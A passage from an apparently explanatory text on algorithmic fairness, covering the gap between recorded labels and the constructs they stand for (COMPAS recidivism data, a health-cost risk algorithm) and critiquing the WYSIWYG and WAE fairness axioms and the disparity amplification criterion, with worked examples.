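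A further assumption about s, the share of hidden reoffenders the model flags, narrows the ranges. If the model flags them as often as recorded reoffenders, s is 70%, and the false positive rates are 15.7% in A and 9.3% in B. If it flags them only as often as other people without a record, s is 20%, and both rates stay at 20%.

The analyst can also vary the detection rate. In the table, s stays at 70% and A's detection rate at 80%, so A's false positive rate stays at 15.7%.

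| Share of B's reoffenders with a record | Reoffenders in B | True false positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 20.0% |
| 80% | 188 | 17.7% |
| 60% | 250 | 13.3% |
| 40% | 375 | 2.0% |

The two groups have equal rates when police record about 69% of B's reoffenders. If the analyst has good reason to think the recorded share is between 75% and 90%, she can conclude that B has the higher rate without knowing the exact share. The data also rule out some combinations of s and the recorded share. If s is 70%, police must record at least about 38% of B's reoffenders, because otherwise B would have more flagged reoffenders than flagged people.

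The same formula applies to the corrected COMPAS figures, in which the false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The calculation assumes that the tool flags hidden reoffenders as often as recorded ones of the same race, which is 72% for Black and 51% for white defendants. If police had caught every Black reoffender but only 80% of white ones, the true false positive rate for white defendants would be about 20%, and the gap would be larger than ProPublica reported. If police had instead caught every white reoffender, the gap would close only if they had caught about 63% of Black ones. On these assumptions, heavier policing of Black people would not explain away ProPublica's finding. Lower arrest rates for Black offenders, which Fogliato and colleagues found for robbery and assault, would narrow the gap. False arrests would add another unknown to the formula.

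Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a sensitivity analysis to test whether a model should use the location of an arrest. Their data on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county recorded rearrests but not reoffending, so they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions about how it relates to location among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests. Leaving location out gave better predictions of reoffending when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people, while including it gave better predictions when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

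Researchers have to use information from outside the data to choose a plausible range. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, explain that many causal models can produce the same dataset. They recommend using experiments and expert knowledge, especially from the social sciences, to choose between such models, and want researchers to state their assumptions about unobserved variables clearly.

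### Health-care cost as a label for health need

Health systems in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex conditions extra help from nurses and more appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial software to select patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

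Obermeyer and colleagues could carry out all five steps because they had the software's inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' medical records. The construct was the need for care, because health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The label was a patient's total medical spending in a year, which the software predicted from the previous year's insurance claims without using race. Spending depends on need, but also on whether the patient seeks and receives treatment.

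Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same score, first on the label and then on health. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
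| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated for cost, so an auditor with only the label would have found little wrong. But at the 97th percentile, above which the software automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Lack of insurance does not explain the gap, because all of the patients were insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may get less care because they have more trouble with transport, work or childcare, and that distrust or discrimination may also reduce the care that Black patients receive. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more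 of the recommended preventive care.

The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because it misses conditions that no doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients receive less care, the records probably leave out more of their illnesses, and the true gap would be larger. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and vital signs, which depend less on a doctor's judgement. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

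To estimate the effect on enrolment, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then tested the effect of changing the label. They trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data, each with a different label, and examined the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model in the remaining third. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

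| Label in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The middle columns show how much of each total the selected patients accounted for. Each model did best on its own label, but the differences were at most 4.4 percentage points, while the share of Black patients among those selected nearly doubled from one model to another. A modeller who compared only overall performance could easily think the three labels were interchangeable. The best model still selected far fewer Black patients than the simulation did, at least partly because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which a model has to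 forecast.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. The software referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and selection by predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers kept the features and training process but replaced the label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This result was experimental, and in 2019 the improved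 version was still planned for a future release.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later returned to the case, using the public version of the data, which is synthetic to protect patients' privacy. They asked what a modeller could do if cost were the only label available, and compared two models that predicted future cost. One used everything known at enrolment, and the other used only current health, leaving out past costs and demographic variables. At every programme size, the model with less information found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and enrolled more Black patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool called AEquity on the same three candidate labels. Its developers report that it can identify the least biased label from a small sample, here 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data.

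### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long had names for the checks that Obermeyer and colleagues made, and Jacobs and Wallach group them under two headings. *Construct reliability* means that similar inputs give similar measurements, even at different times. *Construct validity*, which is always a matter of degree, means that the measurements are meaningful and useful as measurements of the construct.

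A reliability check can expose noise. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher, Tim Clifford, who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, under a model based on his pupils' test results. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. A reliability check can also reveal a faulty recording rule. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured income over a month that started when a person made a claim. Someone paid £1,000 a month, who received it on 30 March and again on 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The developers could have found the problem by moving the starting date and checking whether the measured income changed.

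However, a label can be reliable and still be wrong. If police always patrol the same neighbourhoods, arrest rates may be very stable from year to year. Jacobs and Wallach therefore distinguish seven aspects of validity, which can be applied to cost as a measure of health need:

| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Yes, since sicker patients generally cost more |
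| Content validity | Do they cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, since cost also reflects access to care |
| Convergent validity | Do they agree with established measures of the construct? | Broadly, since cost and need are highly correlated |
| Discriminant validity | Do they also capture something else? | Yes, since equally ill Black and white patients have different costs |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that were not used to build them? | Not equally well, since the same predicted cost goes with worse health among Black patients |
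| Hypothesis validity | Do they support what researchers already believe about the construct? | Only in part: Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic conditions but only 12% higher costs |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use them? | Sicker Black patients lose places to healthier white patients |

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* disputes the value of such checks. It argues that a conventional evaluation of construct or predictive validity would have approved cost as a reliable measure of health-care *use*, and that the real objection to cost is ethical. This is plausible if the evaluator chooses use as the construct or examines all patients together. But Obermeyer and colleagues chose need as the construct and examined each group separately, and cost failed as a measure of need on ordinary statistical grounds. The ethical judgement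 is the earlier decision that the programme should serve need.

These checks apply to any label, including one that software produces. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies them to language models that grade the output of other systems. Here the grade is the observed label, and the quality of the output is the construct.

### Explaining a single decision

The health-cost study compares groups, so it cannot show whether the software treated a particular patient unfairly. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses the construct and observed spaces to examine individual decisions. It focuses on features that stand in for gender and takes the credit-risk label as given.

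One method searches for the smallest sets of facts about a person that guarantee the decision. It starts with all the facts and removes them one by one, restoring a fact only if the decision could change without it. If every such set includes a protected attribute, such as gender, the decision depends directly on that attribute.

In Sonna and Grastien's example, a simple neural network trained on the German credit dataset rates a man called Yahya as a good credit risk. Five facts are enough to guarantee the rating: his age group, his savings, the length of his last credit, his reason for borrowing (to buy a car) and his marital status (single). Gender is not one of the five, but the simplified dataset contains no women who were single and wanted to borrow for a car, so this explanation can apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien call this proxy discrimination.

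Sonna and Grastien assume that the same underlying aptitude, which belongs to the construct space, can show up as different observed facts in men and women. They therefore look for a female counterpart to Yahya's explanation, with the same age group, savings and length of credit, but a different marital status and no condition on the purpose of the loan. The model also rates women who fit this description as good risks, so they count Yahya's decision as fair. They add that a fair explanation may sometimes need to include gender or a proxy for it.

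The result depends on the assumption that no single woman borrows to buy a car, which may be true of this dataset but is not true of the world. It also depends on the two descriptions representing the same aptitude. Sonna and Grastien assume that aptitudes and observed descriptions match one-to-one in each group, but they do not test this against a separate measure of aptitude. Someone who matched Yahya with a different group of women could reach a different verdict about the same decision.

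## Two assumptions about the construct and what each guarantees

When Sonna and Grastien judged Yahya's credit rating fair, they relied on an assumption about how aptitude shows up in men's and women's records. Any claim that decisions are fair with respect to a construct needs such an assumption, because the records do not show the construct. Friedler and colleagues set out two of these assumptions as axioms in 2016. Under "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG), the records reflect the construct accurately. Under "we're all equal" (WAE), all groups have roughly the same distribution of the construct. Friedler and colleagues proved theorems about what a decision-maker can guarantee under each axiom. The axioms and the theorems depend on measures of how far apart people, groups and whole spaces are.

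### Distances between people, groups and spaces

**Additive distortion** measures how much a mapping changes the distances between people. If f maps a space X to a space Y, its distortion ρ_f is the smallest number for which

|d_X(p, q) − d_Y(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ρ_f, for every pair of people p and q.

Ana and Ben had the same grit but survey scores two points apart, so the survey's distortion is at least 2. One badly measured pair is enough to make the distortion high, however well the survey measures everyone else. Distortion also doesn't account for order, so a survey that gave scores of 8, 5 and 2 to people with grit of 2, 5 and 8 would have a distortion of zero.

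**Wasserstein distance** compares two groups in the same space. Picture each group as a pile of earth, and suppose someone has to reshape the first pile into the second. A coupling, ν, is a plan for how much earth to move from each point y to each point y′. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the earth travels under the cheapest plan:

W_d(Y, Y′) = min over couplings ν of ∫ d(y, y′) dν(y, y′).

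If one group's scores are 5 and 8 and the other's are 3 and 6, the way to match them with the least total movement is to move 5 to 3 and 8 to 6. Each score moves by 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 2. For yes/no decisions, with "yes" and "no" at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates.

**Gromov–Wasserstein distance** compares shapes in different spaces, such as a group's grit and its admission ratings. No distance runs from a point in one space to a point in the other, so the measure asks how well a coupling can preserve the distances inside each. Mémoli (2011), in *Gromov–Wasserstein Distances and the Metric Approach to Object Matching*, gives the standard formula, which in its simplest case is

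GW(X, Y) = ½ inf over couplings ν of ∫∫ |d_X(x, x′) − d_Y(y, y′)| dν(x, y) dν(x′, y′).

Here "inf" means the lowest value that any coupling reaches or approaches. Friedler and colleagues cite Mémoli for this distance, but the formula they print averages over the two spaces' distributions, μ_X and μ_Y, instead of over ν. The coupling then has no effect on the integral, so there is nothing to minimise.

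The Gromov–Wasserstein distance from any space to itself is zero (*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, 2025), but the printed formula can give a positive value. When a space with two equally weighted points at distance 1 is compared with itself, the standard formula gives zero because a coupling can match each point with itself. The printed formula gives ¼ because, half the time, two random points from one copy are a different distance apart than two random points from the other. This is presumably a slip, since the infimum over ν would otherwise be pointless. The University of Washington's lecture notes on the paper repeat it.

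Friedler and colleagues also describe the distance as a Wasserstein distance between sets of *pairs* of points, which a standard matching algorithm can compute in time proportional to n⁶ for n points. Mémoli shows that coupling pairs freely gives only a lower bound on the distance, and he constructs two different spaces for which that bound is zero. The n⁶ running time fits the easier problem of computing this bound, since there are n² pairs and the algorithm takes cubic time in the number of pairs.

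Computing the true distance is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026), in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein*, gave what they believe is the first formal proof. Soh (2026), in *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, independently gave a more elementary proof of one case. The theorems about fairness still hold after these corrections, because their proofs don't require computing the distance. But a researcher who wanted to measure it in a simulation with a known construct would have to approximate it.

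### Group skew

Friedler and colleagues want to know whether a mapping treats groups differently from one another. They first shrink each group to a single point and use the Wasserstein distance between two groups as the distance between their points. If there are k groups, and 𝒳 and 𝒴 are the collections of groups in the two spaces, the between-group distortion is

ρ_b = GW(𝒳, 𝒴) / [k(k − 1)/2].

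The within-group distortion is the average change in each group's own shape:

ρ_w = [GW(X₁, Y₁) + … + GW(X_k, Y_k)] / k.

**Group skew** is the ratio σ = ρ_b / ρ_w. If no group changes shape, ρ_w is zero and the ratio is undefined. To avoid this, Friedler and colleagues shift every point randomly within a small radius δ before calculating the two distortions.

They name skew according to the spaces it lies between. *Structural bias* is skew above a threshold t between the construct space and the observed space. *Direct discrimination* is skew above t between the observed space and the decision space. A process is *non-discriminatory* if the skew between the construct space and the decision space is at most t.

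Suppose a college has two applicants from each of two groups, A and B. It turns survey scores into admission ratings and raises B's ratings to match A's.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap between groups | Spread within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grit | 4, 8 | 4, 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Survey score | 5, 8 | 3, 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Rating | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 0 | 2 |

With two groups of two people each, every Gromov–Wasserstein distance here is a quarter of the change in the gap or the spread. The quarters cancel, so the skew is the change in the gap divided by the change in the spread. The skew is 2/1 = 2 from grit to survey score, 2/1 = 2 from survey score to rating, and 0/2 = 0 from grit to rating.

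If t is 1, the survey has structural bias and the whole process is non-discriminatory. The step from scores to ratings counts as direct discrimination, even though it just closes the gap that the survey created. Friedler and colleagues describe the aim as avoiding both structural bias and direct discrimination, but a college that already has biased scores cannot avoid both. It must either correct the skew with an opposite one or pass it on to the ratings.

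The ratio also responds to a change of scale that affects all groups alike, although Friedler and colleagues do not want it to. If the groups' grit had a gap of 6 and a spread of 2, a survey that doubled every number would add 6 to the gap and 2 to the spread, so the skew would be 6/2 = 3. The ratio can make a survey that measures individuals worse look less biased. If the survey in the table had shrunk the spread to 1 instead of 3, with the same gap of 2, the skew would have fallen from 2 to 2/3.

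Group skew also misses reversals, which is more troubling. Suppose A leads B by two points in grit, and B leads A by two points in the survey. The size of the gap is the same, so the skew is zero even though the wrong group is ahead in the survey. This happens because Gromov–Wasserstein distance does not change under any rearrangement that preserves distances. The informal idea of group skew is still clear enough, and the 2021 version of the framework describes it only in words, as the extent to which a mapping treats groups differently.

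### The two axioms

Under WYSIWYG, there is a mapping from the construct space to the observed space with a distortion of at most ε, where ε is small, such as 0.01. In admissions, this means some combination of test scores and school grades compares applicants' true abilities correctly. The wording is slightly too loose, because it requires only that *some* mapping have low distortion, while the theorems need the actual observation process to have low distortion. A survey office that mixed up applicants' scores could satisfy the wording, since a mapping that put the scores back in order would have low distortion.

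Under WAE, the Wasserstein distance between any two groups in the construct space is less than ε. Here too ε has to be small, but the printed axiom requires only that some positive ε exist, which is true of any finite population.

WYSIWYG is an assumption about the mapping between two spaces, while WAE concerns the construct space alone and implies nothing about the records. Either can therefore hold without the other. The police records in the earlier example, with 240 reoffenders in A and 150 in B, fit any of these realities:

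| Actual reoffenders in A and B | WYSIWYG | WAE |
|---|---|---|
| 240 and 150 | Holds | Fails |
| 300 and 300 | Fails | Holds |
| 300 and 500 | Fails | Fails |

Both axioms can hold only if the records show roughly equal rates. These records do not, so at least one axiom must be false, but the records cannot be used to determine which one or whether both are. Yeom and Tschantz later gave exact versions of both axioms in terms of Y′ and Y.

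An analyst can believe in structural bias without assuming WAE, since a survey might exaggerate a real difference between groups. But without WAE or some other information, the analyst cannot tell how much of an observed gap is real. Under WAE, the real gap is zero, so the entire observed gap is due to bias.

WAE has two readings. On the first, the groups are equal in the construct, so any gap between them in the records is an error. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that the verbal questions in the SAT, a US admissions test, work differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. On the second reading, the groups may differ, but the decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same for both, but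 better tests of ability could refute only the first reading, because the second is a moral position.

The choice of axiom also depends on when the college thinks it should assess an applicant. Friedler and colleagues take this point from the economist John Roemer, who asks at what stage of life society should equalise opportunities and after what stage it should hold people responsible for their choices and effort. A college that rewards achievement at the time of application might adopt WYSIWYG if it trusts its tests, or WAE if it thinks the tests favour one culture. A college that wants admissions to offset differences in class background has in effect chosen WAE.

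### What WYSIWYG guarantees

Friedler and colleagues define fairness as a property of the whole path from construct to decision. A mapping f is (ε, ε′)-fair if people within ε of each other in the construct space always receive decisions within ε′ of each other:

d_P(x, y) ≤ ε implies d_O(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′.

A decision-maker controls only the last part of the path, the *mechanism* that turns records into decisions. The mechanism must be "rich", meaning it uses every available decision, so it cannot reject everybody. An **individual fairness mechanism** is a rich mechanism with low distortion.

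Under WYSIWYG, an individual fairness mechanism guarantees fairness (Theorem 4.1). Suppose the observation process has distortion δ and the mechanism has distortion δ′. If two people are within ε in the construct space, they are within ε + δ in the records, and their decisions are within ε + δ + δ′. For example, if every distance runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.02, two such people receive decisions no more than 0.08 apart.

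The theorem assumes low distortion, but its proof uses only the fact that neither step pushes similar people far apart. Low distortion also requires that dissimilar people stay apart. The proof would therefore also work with the weaker individual fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues. A lottery with equal chances satisfies that condition, but it has high distortion if the applicants differ a lot.

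Theorem 4.2 severely limits this guarantee. If the decisions are discrete, such as yes and no, then no rich mechanism is fair, even under WYSIWYG. The argument is easiest to see with a queue. Line up applicants by their records, from someone the college rejects to someone it admits, so that neighbours are never more than δ apart. Somewhere in the line a rejected applicant stands next to an admitted one. Their records differ by at most δ, so under WYSIWYG with error ε they are within δ + ε in the construct space, but their decisions are a full step apart. (The printed theorem has δ − ε, but distortion can increase a distance as well as reduce it.)

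The queue exists only if the records have no large gaps, a condition missing from the printed theorem. Suppose every applicant scores either 2 or 8 and the college admits those above 5. Any two applicants less than six points apart have the same score and receive the same decision, so the rule is perfectly fair at that distance. The printed proof obtains its neighbouring pair by assuming that the mechanism is injective, meaning that no two people receive the same decision, but a yes/no rule for three or more people cannot be injective. Still, a large applicant pool will usually have people just above and just below the cut-off. For such pools the conclusion holds, and Theorem 4.1 is useful only for graded outputs, such as risk scores or interest rates.

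Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem because their condition applies to each person's chance of a decision. But if a college draws separately for two similar applicants with chances of 50% and 51%, they will get different answers half the time. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) examines how to turn such a randomised classifier into a fixed yes/no rule, drawn once from a family of rules. One existing method is almost as unfair to similar people as possible, however fair the original classifier was. The paper's own method loses only a little individual fairness, and most of the rules in its family give most close pairs the same prediction. By the queue argument, a rule cannot do this for all close pairs in a pool without gaps.

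### What WAE guarantees

A **group fairness mechanism** is a rich mechanism that gives all groups similar distributions of decisions. Formally, the Wasserstein distance between any two groups in the decision space is at most ε′. For yes/no decisions this is demographic parity with a tolerance, so ε′ = 0.05 allows acceptance rates to differ by up to five percentage points.

By Theorem 4.3, a group fairness mechanism under WAE guarantees that the skew from construct to decision is at most

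max(ε, ε′) / δ.

The proof assumes WAE, so the groups are within ε of each other in the construct space. The mechanism puts them within ε′ of each other in the decision space, so the gap between any two groups changes by at most the larger of ε and ε′. This is an upper limit on ρ_b. Friedler and colleagues take δ, the radius of the random shifts, as a lower limit on ρ_w, and dividing the upper limit by the lower one gives the bound.

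The proof makes no assumption about the records, so the guarantee holds however biased they are. This is the theorem's main attraction.

But the analyst picks δ, and the bound depends heavily on it. With ε and ε′ both at 0.1, the bound on the skew is 10 if δ is 0.01 and 1 if δ is 0.1, even though the applicants and decisions are the same. Nor does a larger δ really give a stronger guarantee. Friedler and colleagues describe the random shifts as adding an amount of order δ to both ρ_b and ρ_w, but their bound leaves out the addition to ρ_b. The formula's simple underlying point still holds, which is that if groups start out equal and end up equal, the process has not moved them apart.

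The guarantee also covers only groups. In the earlier table, suppose the college gives a rating of 7 to B's applicant with a grit of 4 and a 5 to the one with a grit of 8. B's ratings are still 5 and 7 and the skew is still 0, although the college has ranked B's applicants in the wrong order. Demographic parity has the same weakness.

### Whether each worldview permits only one mechanism

Friedler and colleagues conclude from the theorems that, under WYSIWYG, only individual fairness mechanisms achieve fairness, and group fairness mechanisms are unfair. They also conclude that, under structural bias, only group fairness mechanisms achieve non-discrimination, and individual fairness mechanisms are discriminatory.

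The first half fails when both axioms hold. Dwork and colleagues had already proved that if two groups are close together under the similarity metric, any individually fair classifier gives them similar acceptance rates. If the members of the two groups are paired so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, individual fairness ensures that the chances of acceptance within each pair differ by no more than the distance between its two members. The groups' acceptance rates therefore differ by no more than the average distance over all pairs, which is the Wasserstein distance between the groups. If that distance is 0.03, the rates differ by at most three percentage points. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge this as a special case in their review of earlier work, but they state their general claim without the exception.

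When the groups do differ, group and individual fairness conflict, but how severely depends on how strictly one defines individual fairness. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, look for the most accurate predictions that satisfy demographic parity. Requiring accuracy excludes trivial solutions such as giving everyone the same score. They compare two definitions of individual fairness. The stricter one limits the difference between two people's outcomes to a fixed multiple of the difference between their qualifications, so equally qualified people from different groups must get identical outcomes. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the most accurate predictions under parity violate this stricter definition unless the original predictions already satisfy parity.

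Their looser definition has the same form as Friedler and colleagues' definition. It requires that people within ε of each other receive outcomes within δ. The two goals can be compatible under this definition. Suppose a model gives group A scores of 5 and 8 and group B scores of 3 and 6, and the groups are the same size. The most accurate way to equalise them is to lower A's scores by one point and raise B's by one, so that both groups have 4 and 7. Someone in A who originally scored 5 now has 4, while someone in B with the same original score would have 6. That violates the strict definition, but it satisfies the looser one if δ is at least ε + 2. If δ is only ε + 1, the college can still close half the gap. Xu and Strohmer prove more generally that some partial reduction of the disparity is possible whenever ε is less than δ.

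Dwork and colleagues propose a different compromise, called fair affirmative action. They match each member of a disadvantaged group with a mix of members of the other group, keeping the total distance between matched people as small as possible. They then choose an individually fair classifier for the other group and give each member of the disadvantaged group the average treatment of their matches. The groups have nearly equal rates, and similar people within each group still receive similar treatment. Similar people from different groups may be treated differently, but the average violation is no greater than the average distance between matched people.

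The claim about structural bias is also incomplete. To show that an individual fairness mechanism discriminates, Friedler and colleagues imagine two groups that differ in the construct and differ even more in the records. The mechanism preserves the exaggerated difference. But a page earlier, they use the same case to show that a group fairness mechanism also discriminates, because it erases the real difference. If the real gap is 2 and the recorded gap is 4, the individual fairness mechanism leaves a gap of 4 and the group fairness mechanism leaves none. A group fairness mechanism is the right remedy for structural bias only if WAE also holds.

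A decision-maker who knew the form of the bias would not need to assume WAE. In the table above, the survey score equals 0.75 × grit + 2 in group A and 0.75 × grit in group B. A college that knew both formulas could calculate each applicant's grit from the score and treat equally gritty applicants alike, even if the groups differed in grit. Friedler and colleagues mention a project by Joseph and colleagues that tries to learn such formulas for each group, which they describe as a bridge between the two worldviews. Their claim that no mechanism can guarantee fairness under structural bias holds only for a decision-maker who knows too little about the bias to undo it.

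### The objection that nobody can know the construct

Poe and El Mestari object to drawing any conclusion from a space that nobody can observe. They argue that blaming group skew on data collection methods requires assuming that a construct space exists and that we have knowledge of it that nobody can have. They think Friedler and colleagues make a mistake common in the field by treating any difference between groups' outcomes as an inaccuracy. Some differences are real, and an accurate model trained on a representative sample will reproduce them.

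Part of this criticism rests on a misreading of group skew. Poe and El Mestari take it to mean that groups differ, and in their experiments they calculate it within one dataset, as the variance between groups divided by the variance within them. Friedler and colleagues instead define it by comparing two spaces. If one group leads by two points in both grit and survey scores, the groups differ but the skew is zero. The framework therefore allows real differences between groups, and only WAE excludes them.

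Poe and El Mestari also describe direct discrimination as just statistical inaccuracy, which ordinary machine learning already tries to remove. This is right if accuracy is measured against the records. But in the admissions table, the college deliberately departs from the survey scores, and its ratings reflect the two groups' equal grit better than the scores did.

The 2021 version of the framework, published before this critique, contains an answer to the main objection. Someone who trains a model on data as given also assumes something about the construct, namely WYSIWYG, usually without noticing. A representative sample does not remove the need for this assumption, because even a perfectly random sample of arrest records would leave out offences that never led to an arrest.

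This answer treats the two axioms alike, so it does not amount to a defence of WAE. A gap in the records is evidence of bias only for someone who already has a reason to believe that the groups are equal, and the gap cannot supply that reason. Poe and El Mestari are right to resist that inference. Citing the gap as proof that the groups differ is circular in the same way.

Some constructs can also be checked indirectly. Obermeyer and colleagues' laboratory results, for example, were enough to reject WYSIWYG for health-care costs. A college with no second measure can still work out its decisions under each axiom and see which applicants get a different result. Some claims need neither axiom. An analyst can report that a model predicts rearrest equally well for two groups without assuming anything about reoffending, but a judge who reads the score as the risk of a new crime needs an assumption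 about how rearrest relates to reoffending.

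## Disparity amplification: comparing predictions with the construct

Yeom and Tschantz worked out which of the four group tests suits which assumption about the construct. Instead of using group skew, they more simply compare how much a model's predictions differ by group with how much the construct does. An earlier version of their paper, *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (2018), covered demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The version published in 2021 adds calibration.

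### Output disparity and disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz measure the gap between two groups by **total variation distance**. For two variables Y₀ and Y₁ that take a finite number of values, it is

d_tv(Y₀, Y₁) = ½ Σ |Pr(Y₀ = y) − Pr(Y₁ = y)|, summed over every value y.

Suppose a tool rates 50% of one group low-risk, 30% medium-risk and 20% high-risk, while in another group the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, and half their sum, 20 points, is the total variation distance. It is the share of either group whose ratings would have to change for the two distributions to match. For yes/no predictions, it equals the difference in positive rates.

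The **output disparity** of a model is the total variation distance between the two groups' predictions. A model has **disparity amplification** if its output disparity is larger than the groups' disparity in the construct:

d_tv(Ŷ | Z = 0, Ŷ | Z = 1) > d_tv(Y' | Z = 0, Y' | Z = 1).

The criterion permits some output disparity because an accurate model may need it. For example, a model that predicts physical strength would be inaccurate if it had to give men and women the same predictions. The construct disparity is a natural limit because a model that always predicted the construct correctly would have exactly that output disparity, so perfect accuracy cannot justify a larger one.

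United States guidelines on employment discrimination use a ratio instead of a difference. Under their four-fifths rule, one group's rate of favourable outcomes should be at least 80% of the other's. Unlike the difference, the ratio depends on which outcome is compared. In the invented example, a model that reproduces the police records flags 24% of group A and 15% of group B. The favourable outcome is not being flagged, and the rates are 76% for A and 85% for B, so the ratio is 89% and the model passes. An analyst who compared the rates of being flagged would get a ratio of 62.5%, although the difference is nine points in both cases.

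Other researchers measure amplification against the label. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on software that grades English language learners, measures how much the gap in high scores between learners and other students grows from the training data to the model's predictions. By that measure, a model that reproduces its training labels amplifies nothing. If human graders had marked learners too harshly, their bias would be part of the baseline. Yeom and Tschantz would instead use the gap in the true quality of the students' work as the baseline.

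### When a worldview supports a test

Yeom and Tschantz also need a measure of how well a model predicts the construct. **Construct accuracy** is the share of correct predictions, averaged over the two groups:

½ [Pr(Y' = Ŷ | Z = 0) + Pr(Y' = Ŷ | Z = 1)].

Construct accuracy is an average that gives both groups equal weight. If 90% of people belong to one group, a model that is right about all of them and wrong about everyone else is correct for 90% of people, but its construct accuracy is 50%. A model with a construct accuracy of 100% is **construct optimal**.

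An analyst usually cannot calculate construct accuracy or disparity amplification, because both depend on Y'. Yeom and Tschantz use them to choose between tests that an analyst *can* calculate. For this they restate the two axioms exactly, without the tolerance ε that made the original wording loose:

- **WAE**: Y' is independent of Z, so the construct has the same distribution in both groups.
- **WYSIWYG**: Y' = Y, so every person's label equals their construct.

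They doubt that either holds exactly in practice, and also define intermediate worldviews. In their terms, a worldview *motivates* a test if two conditions are met whenever the worldview is true:

- No model that passes the test has disparity amplification.
- Every construct-optimal model passes the test.

Both conditions are necessary. A test that rejected every model would meet the condition about amplification, and a test that accepted every model would meet the condition about optimal models. The results for the four tests are:

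| Test | Does passing rule out amplification? | Does a perfect predictor of the construct pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Yes, under any worldview | Only under WAE |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under WYSIWYG | Yes, under WYSIWYG |
| Predictive parity | No | Yes, under WYSIWYG |
| Calibration | No, once someone applies a threshold | Yes, under WYSIWYG |

WAE therefore motivates demographic parity, and WYSIWYG motivates equalized odds. People who agree that a model should not amplify disparities may still disagree about which test to apply, because they make different assumptions about the construct.

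### Demographic parity

A model that satisfies demographic parity has an output disparity of zero. A construct disparity cannot be less than zero, so the model cannot have amplified it. This argument does not depend on the records, or on WAE or any other worldview.

WAE is needed only for the condition about optimal models. A perfect predictor has Ŷ = Y', so its predictions have the same distribution in both groups only if the construct does. Under WAE, the construct disparity is zero, so any output disparity is an amplification and only demographic parity avoids it.

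If WAE is false, demographic parity has a cost. Yeom and Tschantz prove that the construct accuracy of a model that satisfies it is at most

1 − ½ d_tv(Y' | Z = 0, Y' | Z = 1).

Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another reoffend, and a model flags the same share r of both. If r is between 20% and 40%, the model must miss reoffenders who make up at least 40% − r of the first group, and wrongly flag at least r − 20% of the second. These minimum error rates add up to 20% and average 10%, so construct accuracy averaged over the two groups is at most 90%. Any r outside this range gives a lower maximum.

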